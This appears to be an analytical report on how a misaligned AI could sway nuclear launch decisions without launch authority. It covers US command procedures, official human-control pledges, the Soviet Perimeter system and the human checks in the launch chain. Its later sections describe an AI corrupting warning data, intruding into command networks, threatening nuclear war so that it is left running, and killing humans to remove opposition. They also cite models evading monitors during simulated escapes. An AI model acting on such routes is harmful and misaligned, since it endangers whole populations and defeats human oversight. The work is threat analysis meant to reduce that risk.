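# How a misaligned advanced AI could influence the use of nuclear weapons

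## How a nuclear launch is decided and what a misaligned AI is

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Each has sensors, communication links, procedures and people for detecting an attack, deciding how to respond and sending orders to its forces. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Could an advanced AI with aims its makers did not intend help bring about the use of these weapons without having been given the power to launch them? That depends on how a launch order comes about, and the American procedure is the best known publicly.

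### How the United States would answer an attack

If Russia fired nuclear missiles at the United States, an intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine stationed closer to the coast would take about 15 (Blair, 2018, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*). Every step that follows would have to fit within those times if the president wanted to respond before the warheads landed.

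Infrared satellites would detect the attack first, because a large rocket engine gives off a plume of heat. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes this detection as almost instantaneous, while *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) says it comes within minutes of liftoff. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center, the war room in the Pentagon.

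Warning crews then have three minutes from the first reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. Blair says they have to assess some event every day, often a civilian or military missile launch. Five large radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts are the second source of warning. They have a range of about 3,000 miles, so they would detect intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes after launch. The warning system compares the two sources because they work on different physical principles (dual phenomenology), but Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure may decide before the radar data arrives.

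Meanwhile officials confer by secure phone. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a series of conferences that first weigh the warning data, then coordinate a response, and finally oversee the sending of orders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers bring in steadily more senior people and add the president when they judge it necessary, though in a sudden massive attack they would probably add the president at once. Blair describes a less orderly process. In exercises, and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the call.

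That commander briefs the president on the options and their consequences, sometimes in as little as 30 seconds. The options are in a "black book" inside the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. A former aide likened the simplified list to a Denny's breakfast menu. Knight-Boyle and Hays say that the football also holds communications equipment, but Blair says that it does not. The president may choose from the list, wait, or ask for a new option, though planners have time to prepare one only for a small number of weapons. Nobody else has to agree to the order, including the defence secretary, who is commonly believed to confirm it.

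The president then reads a code from a card, the "biscuit", to prove his identity to the war room, which takes seconds. This code does not unlock the weapons. The command centres hold the codes that do, and staff there turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, the unlock codes and a set of authentication codes. Knight-Boyle says the message takes one minute to send, while Blair says it takes a couple of minutes. Launch crews compare its authentication codes with a sealed set in their own safe. Blair points out that because the command centres hold all the codes in the message, a match shows only that it came from a command centre, and the crew assumes that the president ordered it.

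Five crews of two officers share control of fifty missiles in silos, and two crews can launch them by turning their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. The first missiles could leave two minutes after the crews receive the order, and Blair estimates that as many as 400 could be launched within five minutes of the president giving it. On a submarine, four people take part, and the missiles are ready after about 15 minutes, though Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, puts it at 12 minutes. Nobody can recall either kind of missile after launch. Bombers take about eight hours to reach their targets, and commanders can call them back.

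The table compares the time the steps take with the flight times of the two kinds of incoming missile. The last two rows are calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Step | Attack by intercontinental missile (about 30 min) | Attack by submarine-launched missile (about 15 min) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | almost at once, or within minutes | almost at once, or within minutes |
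| Crews give a first assessment | about 3 min after the first reports | about 3 min after the first reports |
| Radars pick up the missiles | about 10 min after launch | depends on where the submarine fires |
| Commander briefs the president | 30 seconds or more | 30 seconds or more |
| War room authenticates and sends the order | 1 to 2 min | 1 to 2 min |
| All US silo missiles leave | within 5 min of the president's order | within 5 min of the president's order |
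| Latest moment for an order that saves the silo missiles | minute 25 | minute 10 |
| Most that remains for conferring, briefing and choosing | about 22 min, or 15 after waiting for the radars | about 7 min |

These are upper limits that assume every phone call connects. Published estimates of the time the president has are much lower. Blair puts it at six minutes or less, Knight-Boyle at less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, at two to three at best in a thirty-minute attack. Much of the difference between these estimates probably comes from how much time each author deducts for confirming that the attack is real and for finding the president and the advisers. Lewis subtracts only the launch process and gets a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, within which the warning crews, the officials and the president must all act in turn.

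The decision is rushed because an attack could destroy the silos, the bombers on the ground and the command system. Submarines at sea can wait, and Blair thinks they could wait for months. A president willing to retaliate with submarines alone therefore has far more time than the table suggests, as long as the means of sending an order survive. American policy allows that choice but also keeps the option of launching on warning, which means firing before any warhead has exploded.

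A president can also start the procedure by contacting the war room unprompted, in which case there is no deadline. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the officers on duty would ask questions and convene advisers, and that they have a duty to refuse an illegal order. Blair is not reassured, pointing out that the order normally goes from the Pentagon straight to the launch crews and that a cancellation from Strategic Command would almost certainly reach them too late. Both may be right, because Kehler is talking about what officers would do before the message goes out and Blair about what they could do afterwards.

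### The functions of NC3 and the two kinds of control

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* lists five essential functions of NC3, which fairly closely follow the events described above. The satellites, radars and warning crews perform "detection, warning and attack characterization". "Adaptive nuclear planning" produces the black book and any new option the president asks for. "Decision-making conferencing" is the series of calls. The war room and the launch crews handle "receiving and executing Presidential orders". The last function, "enabling the management and direction of forces", is the ongoing work of tracking weapons and crews and keeping them ready.

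An older list, which Cortino and Murphy take from a Pentagon handbook, uses different names and has one broader category. Instead of the Review's detection and warning, it has "situation monitoring", which includes field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources as well as sensor data. The broader category is more useful for studying AI influence, because a president who hears that missiles may be on the way already has some idea, from analysts, allies and the news, of what Russia has been doing that week.

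The physical extent of the system is hard to define for the same reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that far more military networks and sensors lie outside NC3 but still feed into it. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries most that nuclear decision-makers may not know when AI in those outer systems has shaped the information they see.

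A nuclear command system must meet two requirements. Positive control means the weapons always work when the president orders their use, and negative control means they never work otherwise, whether because of an accident, a thief or a mutinous officer. Americans often call the pair the "always/never" rule. To maintain positive control, the military keeps spare command posts in aircraft and sends the same message over several radio and satellite channels. Negative control relies on electronic locks on the weapons, a rule that two people must act together, and splitting secret knowledge so that no one person knows enough to arm a weapon.

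Preventing unauthorised use can conflict with ensuring that a genuine order is carried out, because an extra lock or signature could stop a genuine order, while a shortcut might help an impostor. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) find the same tension in *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of nuclear-armed states, where the need to prevent unauthorised use conflicts with the need to be able to launch even after a surprise attack.

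Negative control guards against a launch without an order, but not against a real order that a president gives for a bad reason. Knight-Boyle considers the chance of a launch without a presidential order extremely low, and credits the locks, codes and two-person rules for this. To prevent a launch based on a miscalculation or misunderstanding, she writes, the system relies on people, their respect for procedure and law, and their willingness to stand up to a president. An AI might still affect what those people believe, even if it could not forge any codes.

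### Who decides in other countries

According to a paper from the Nautilus Institute, one leader seems to hold the authority to use nuclear weapons in nearly every nuclear-armed state, but the arrangements around that leader vary. In Russia the president decides. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have briefcases connected to the same command network, and outsiders do not know for certain whether the president's order needs one of theirs to take effect. China's nuclear forces are under the Central Military Commission, which the Communist Party's leader chairs, and China publishes almost nothing about how the commission would decide. In France the president decides, and in Britain the prime minister does. The British prime minister also writes "letters of last resort" telling the captains of missile submarines what to do if an attack has cut all communications. Hays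 knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry similar letters. India and Pakistan have formal committees. In India, only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorise use. Pakistan's National Command Authority, also under the prime minister, includes both ministers and senior military officers.

A committee gives an outsider more people to mislead, though less so if all of them read the same intelligence summary.

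### What counts as a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Having aims here means that the system selects actions for their results and tries another way when something blocks it, much as a chess program does. It does not require consciousness or malice. Unintended aims can arise because developers train a modern model by rewarding the outputs they want, rather than writing out its goals line by line, and the model may learn to pursue something other than what they intended. For instance, a company that rewards a model for finishing its tasks could end up with one that treats its overseers' restrictions as obstacles to get around.

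Faulty warning software differs from a misaligned AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the AI now in nuclear systems as narrow: it does one bounded task, cannot carry knowledge over to another and does not grasp the wider context. One example is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. If such a tool mistook a harmless object for a missile, the error would serve no purpose, and the tool would do nothing to defend it. An operator would catch the error by calling a radar station and hearing that the sky was empty. A misaligned AI with access to the same network might anticipate that call and plan around it.

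Accounts differ on how much nuclear systems already use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop whose participants said AI was already used in early warning and signals processing. Shanahan, writing a few months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as AI, since the workshop counted older rule-based software.

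A misaligned AI also differs from an AI that a hostile state uses as a weapon. The state's AI has a government behind it that has aims, fears retaliation and can communicate with its rivals, and deterrence was designed for governments. But a misaligned AI could do damage by the same means as a state's weapon. Shanahan expects adversaries to fake recordings of leaders and to use language models for tailored disinformation during a crisis. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, names inaccurate information entering intelligence or command systems as the key AI risk to nuclear weapons. The two cases can also overlap. If a state sent an AI to spy on a rival's command network and the AI went on to alter data there against its instructions, the state's operation would have become a case of misalignment.

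Third, a misaligned AI can be confused with a machine that has formal power to launch nuclear weapons, like the doomsday computers in films. Such a machine could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its designers asked, because they might have given it the wrong rule or its sensors might fail. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike such a machine, a misaligned AI might have no official connection to nuclear forces. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that autonomous agents might take over the command system, and one suggestion was that an agent might do so to prevent a launch. Misalignment alone does not determine whether an AI would try to cause a launch or prevent one.

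How much such a system could do depends on its abilities, which have grown quickly. The strongest public models of late 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that the best of them succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that frontier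 models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that recent ones, when instructed to escape weak simulated enclosures, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. In September 2025 Shanahan thought language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. They have since become much less brittle, but probably more opaque.

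## Launch authority, influence and the human-only rule

No government has announced that an AI may order a nuclear strike, and most of the public debate is about making sure that no government ever allows it. A rule that only humans may order a strike protects less than it seems to if an AI could influence the decision without having the authority to make it.

### Authority, control and influence

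Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons. Control is the practical ability to fire the weapons or stop them from firing, with or without the right to do so. An American president has authority but very little control, because his code does not unlock the weapons. Missile crews have no right to decide on nuclear war, but once they have received a valid message, they can fire regardless of what anyone else wants by then.

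A person or machine has influence over the use of nuclear weapons if acting differently would have changed the chance that someone uses them. This broad definition includes advisers, spies, radar technicians and, to a tiny degree, voters, so it matters how much influence an AI has and whether it makes nuclear use more or less likely.

Someone can have influence without authority or control. A ship's captain has the authority to set the course, and the helmsman controls the wheel. The clerk ashore who drew the chart has neither, but if he left out a reef, the captain may order the ship onto it. The helmsman will obey, and the log will show a proper order from the captain. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, also had this kind of influence. He couldn't launch anything himself, but his superiors relied on his reports.

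### The argument in three premises

The usual reassurance about AI and nuclear weapons, written out in full, goes like this:

1. Only a human can order a launch.
2. No AI can reach the systems that carry the order.
3. The human's reasons for ordering a launch do not depend on anything an AI can alter.

Therefore, an AI without launch authority cannot bring about nuclear use.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. An AI that could neither give an order nor forge one would have to influence the person who gives it, and premise 3 rules that out. Without premise 3, the argument fails, even if the other two are certain.

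People who offer the reassurance usually leave premise 3 unstated. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, observes that most people think first of national leaders handing their judgement to a machine, which is a worry about premise 1. Premise 3 is also hard to believe once stated, because it requires that no AI could alter any of the satellite data, intelligence, advice or news that a president would use to decide.

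Three of the four routes to influence undermine premise 3. Corrupted warning data would give the president a false reason to launch, and an AI that steered him or his advisers might do the same. If a rival state put its forces on alert partly because an AI provoked it, the president's information about the alert could be accurate. The fourth route, intrusion into command networks, undermines premise 2, although an intruder who changed what commanders see without altering their orders would also undermine premise 3.

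None of these routes directly undermines premise 1, but governments can make it false by letting a machine give the launch order or decide who may give it.

Premise 3 is so broad that a single counterexample, possibly a trivial one, would refute it. Refuting it would show that the argument is unsound, but not that an AI could start a nuclear war. To judge that, someone would still have to examine how much an AI could alter and whether anyone would notice.

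### What governments have promised

Much of the support for premise 1 comes from recent official promises. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, describes their origin in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*. When he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon staff found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the commitment got into the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* almost because the staff had bigger things to worry about.

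According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made some statement on the subject. Israel and North Korea are not on its list. The table gives the key wording of the main texts, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and the latest American-Chinese understanding, as Faisal (2026) quotes it in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*.

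| Date | Who | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Advice before a nuclear decision and action after it |
| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | a human "in the loop", who takes part in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | The same, for starting and for ending nuclear use |
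| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision alone |
| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Action after the decision |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | The whole command system |
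| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, as the US treasury secretary described it | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major military action, without naming nuclear weapons |

Both texts of 2022 include the word "informing", which covers the stage at which satellites, analysts and advisers shape what a president believes. This comes close to a promise about premise 3. But a government can keep people involved in informing the president and still use AI for much of the work. McGuire told ChinaTalk that those who summarise the policy as "no AI in NC3" have it badly wrong, and that AI has to be throughout the system. An analyst who reads an AI's summary and passes it on would seem to satisfy the wording, even if the summary is false.

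The phrase "in the loop" also leaves the matter unsettled. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets, and "on the loop" if they can stop the weapon but it does not need their approval. These definitions make sense for a drone, but it is much less clear what they would mean for a stream of satellite data. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or begun talks on how to put the principle into practice.

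The Biden-Xi statement is the narrowest of these texts on nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence into their separate accounts of a meeting, which he counts as a win by the standards of nuclear diplomacy with China. The sentence provides no means of verification and does not cover the sensors and advisers that a launch decision would rely on.

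Section 1638 is American law, but Congress worded it as a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle. Vaddi thinks it goes further than the other texts in one way, because "positive human actions" suggests that a person must act at each step down the chain, for instance a regional commander as well as the president. However, the section applies only after the president has decided. Vaddi adds that Congress also promoted AI for decision support before that point, including merging sensor and intelligence data, and told the Pentagon to make sure this added no risk.

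The UN resolution is the broadest text. In it, the General Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish policies barring their command systems from autonomously starting a decision on nuclear use. In the preamble, it expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and about intrusion, both of which can affect what a leader believes.

The resolution passed its committee stage by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. No nuclear state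 voted in favour, and the three not on that list, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies.

The United States, Britain and France voted against a demand that closely resembles their own 2022 promise. They probably objected less to the principle than to other states setting rules for their command systems. UN General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding in any case.

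Several governments have since added statements. China wrote in November 2025 that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility". India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. In May 2026 Russia reported that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment of 2022, including the word "informing". Phrases such as "ultimate responsibility" would still allow a machine to largely shape a decision, as long as a person was responsible for it. Russia has also opposed putting the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition.

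However, the published version of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI omits the promise of human control over nuclear weapons that appeared in a 2023 draft (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI, and Bessent's wording seems to assume that AI will make the decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither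 government has explained how the understanding would work. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons held a conference, which all nine nuclear states boycotted, and called on those states to ensure human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Outsiders cannot verify these promises, and any government could drop its own. They are still decent evidence of what leaders want, because leaders have little reason to give up launch authority. They are weaker evidence of what would happen once a nuclear war had begun. McGuire defends the human-only rule only for the first decision to use nuclear weapons, and told ChinaTalk that after it "all bets are off" and AI might make some of the later ones. Vaddi can imagine that decades from now a president might approve a broad option and leave autonomous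 systems to find the targets, though he says no American nuclear weapon works that way today.

### Perimeter and automated retaliation

The Soviet Union came closer to making premise 1 false than any other state is known to have. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how its Cold War system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, worked. After someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

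A human would still have ordered the launch, so premise 1 held, but only barely, because a machine determined which human had the authority. That official would have had little time, few people to consult and strong reason to think that his country's leaders were dead. False sensor readings and a broken link could in principle have put him in that position when no attack had happened.

The purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the leadership. McGuire offers a different explanation, that Moscow did not trust its own people to fire. He thinks the United States does not have this problem and so would gain very little from automation.

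Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, disagreed in 2019. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. An enemy certain of retaliation would have less reason to strike first. One could add that this certainty would also give a president less reason to launch on warning, before anyone knew whether the attack was real.

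The objections to automated retaliation are serious, though. Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and people caught the errors. A system built to replace those people would have almost no data from real nuclear wars to train on. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a modern version of Perimeter built on machine learning would be harder to understand than the original, which followed fixed rules, and that a hacker might use it to start a war between two enemies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also considers automated retaliation highly risky and advises against it in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

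Schwartz and Horowitz focus mainly on a different use of automation, making threats believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, provided the other can still swerve. A leader who handed the launch decision to a computer would be doing something similar, since the computer would retaliate even if doing so was suicidal.

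Survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Respondents first read a vague Russian warning to NATO to keep its missiles and strike aircraft out of the fight, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention.

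In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, 35 per cent thought Russia was likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56 per cent thought so when the threat was explicit. When a machine rather than Putin would decide, respondents put the probability of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the share strongly opposed to defying Russia was 20 per cent rather than 11.

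In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) also surveyed 117 members of the British parliament. These politicians were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, even though they did not find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure how believable the automated threat was, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and that this uncertainty made some of them cautious.

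These results come from a questionnaire, and its scenario made Russia's threat easier to believe. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, and in the first survey those given the automated version also read that the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving that, because it would be unlikely to publish the source code and its rivals would know it had reason to bluff. The experiments also measured how people respond to such a threat, not whether any leader would build the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz think most would not, and that the temptation is strongest for a state that is losing a conventional war or fears a first strike would kill its leaders. Premise 1 therefore looks sound for now in most countries, and least secure in a desperate one.

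### What the people in the chain can check

If a human gives the launch order, other humans still have to carry it out. One of them might stop a mistaken order, but that depends largely on what each of them can check.

War room staff can confirm that the caller is the president, and launch crews can confirm only that a command centre sent the message. Neither authentication check can show whether the beliefs behind the order are true or whether someone deceived the president into giving it.

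The war room officers' duty to refuse an illegal order would not help much here. If a president honestly believed that missiles were on the way, an order to retaliate might well be lawful, given what everyone in the room understood the facts to be.

The two-person rule has a similar limit. The Pentagon requires at least two authorised people for any task that gives access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. This protects well against a single officer who is disturbed, bribed or careless. But both members of a launch crew read the same message and neither has seen the warning data, so if the order is genuine but mistaken, neither will catch the mistake. The rule also does not apply to the president.

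In 1973, during the Watergate scandal, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training in California to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that he did not need to know. It removed him from the course, and a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

The Air Force's alarm was understandable, because if every crew investigated the president's state of mind before turning its keys, no enemy could be sure that the United States would retaliate. But nobody answered Hering's question, which also applies to a sane president who has false information. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger later said that in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency he had told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal power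 to give that instruction.

Others have proposed formally requiring a second official's consent. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, professors at Columbia University, suggested in 2018 that the defence secretary should certify that an order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. Another proposal would require the agreement of officials next in line for the presidency, such as the vice president. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016 would go further and forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. None of these proposals has become law.

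These checks would help most against a reckless president acting unprompted, when there is time to find the second official. They would help much less against corrupted warnings. Betts and Waxman, like Markey and Lieu, leave the president free to respond to a nuclear attack, because a consultation could use up the few minutes available. A convincing false warning would make the president and the people around him believe that such an attack was under way.

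Even when there is time, the second official helps only if he has his own information. Suppose, for illustration, that a false picture of events would convince any one official half the time. Two officials who relied on separate sources would both believe it a quarter of the time. If they read the same briefing and always reacted to it the same way, both would believe it half the time, and the second official would add no protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or attacker defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

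### Is keeping the decision human enough?

Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military strategy, argues for premise 1 in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026). His main reason is political. Leaders would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, he argues, so they will certainly not let one make the most important decision of their lives. Dictators, he adds, are even less inclined to share power. He thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily on the human-only rule because neither would ever have considered letting a machine decide.

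Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They need it to find small moving targets and strike them repeatedly, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret project.

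Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-only rule necessary but "woefully insufficient" in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). In an editorial a month later, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he writes that AI tools may distort the information people use and the choices they consider, and that commanders under pressure may receive a menu of options drawn up by an algorithm. Leaders under stress are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. The association had already argued in *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that the main international initiatives did not adequately address the dangers of AI systems that support decisions.

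These positions are closer than they look, because Singer is writing about who decides and Kimball about what that person has been led to believe. Singer also warns that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and faster weapons, and notes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state. His article therefore supports premise 1 and gives good reasons to doubt premise 3.

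They differ more on what to do. Singer has little patience with "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, and would rather limit hypersonic missiles, which leave leaders less time to think. Kimball wants a binding commitment to human control, backed by "firebreaks" in command systems that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. He would also keep AI-assisted warning software physically disconnected from launch systems and bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. A firebreak would help if a machine tried to act alone, but not if a misinformed president gave the approval.

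AI is already part of the work that comes before a decision. In a March 2026 statement to Congress quoted by Kimball, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, where they help to analyse and interpret huge streams of data. This is consistent with Singer's expectation that leaders will keep the decision and never follow an AI blindly against their own judgement. But a president whose judgement is based on what such systems have selected and summarised may never notice a conflict between that judgement and the AI.

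## Why a misaligned AI might seek or avoid nuclear war

An AI that could influence a nuclear decision might push towards war or away from it, depending on how a war would affect its chances of achieving its aims. Those aims might have nothing to do with weapons.

### Four ways nuclear war could bear on an AI's aims

An AI might seek nuclear war to remove human opposition. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Systems with very different goals could therefore all come into conflict with the people who control the resources and the switch. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have mostly worried about an AI pursuing its assigned goal in an unforeseen and disastrous way, and have neglected the possibility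 that it might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Nuclear war would appeal to such an AI because it would destroy the governments and armies that could stop it.

An AI could benefit from threatening nuclear war even if an actual war would be a disaster for it. It might, for instance, use the threat to demand that its operators leave it running. But it would have to make the threat openly, which would give people a chance to respond, and they would have to believe that it was able and willing to carry it out. An AI that needs the power grid as much as they do would have trouble convincing them it was willing.

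An AI that isn't hostile could also cause a war as a side effect of an unrelated plan, if it gave too little weight to that risk. For example, it might break into military computers only to get more processing power, and the officers who found the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a rival state's attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a similar danger between states, in which a government enters a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks have already compromised its forces. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that very rapid AI progress would raise the risk of nuclear war in any case, because it would disrupt the current balance between states.

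Finally, an AI might try to prevent a war that would destroy things it needed, but this could also be dangerous. If the AI secretly suppressed warnings or blocked orders, it would weaken the government's positive control of its weapons, and officers who discovered the interference might conclude that an enemy was disarming them before an attack.

### The case that an AI needs people alive

The main argument that an AI would avoid nuclear war is that it could not survive one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues more generally that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. Its electricity comes from power plants that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge needed is in the heads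 of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

An AI might be able to teach itself all this, but it would have to practise to be confident that it had. Humans would notice an AI manufacturing chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

Such an AI might prefer a pandemic to nuclear war, which destroys machinery as well as people. But nuclear war has the advantage that it would leave many people alive who could still do the work the AI needs. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how many people that work would require. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and directs workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might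 be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone lines are scattered around the world and each needs somebody on site.

They disagree even more about when an AI could do without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra believes the main thing holding back humanoid robots is poor software, which is improving quickly, while Lee thinks their hands, batteries and repair costs are serious obstacles too. He also suspects that if every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to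 train AI on those workers' skills, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

If Cotra is right, an AI's dependence on people will protect them less as companies automate their factories for ordinary commercial reasons, even if no AI secretly prepares. An AI also would not need a complete industrial economy when a war began, if it expected surviving chips and fuel to last until it could rebuild the rest. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* sets a stricter condition, that the AI would first need robots and secret data centres able to survive retaliation. It also points out that taking power in other countries might serve an AI better than fighting them.

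The argument from dependence also holds only if the AI has long-term goals. AI Impacts concedes that an AI without them would have no particular reason to preserve itself, but adds that it would also have less reason to seek power. This reply addresses deliberate war better than it addresses side effects, because an AI concerned only with finishing its current task might ignore what happens to the power grid afterward.

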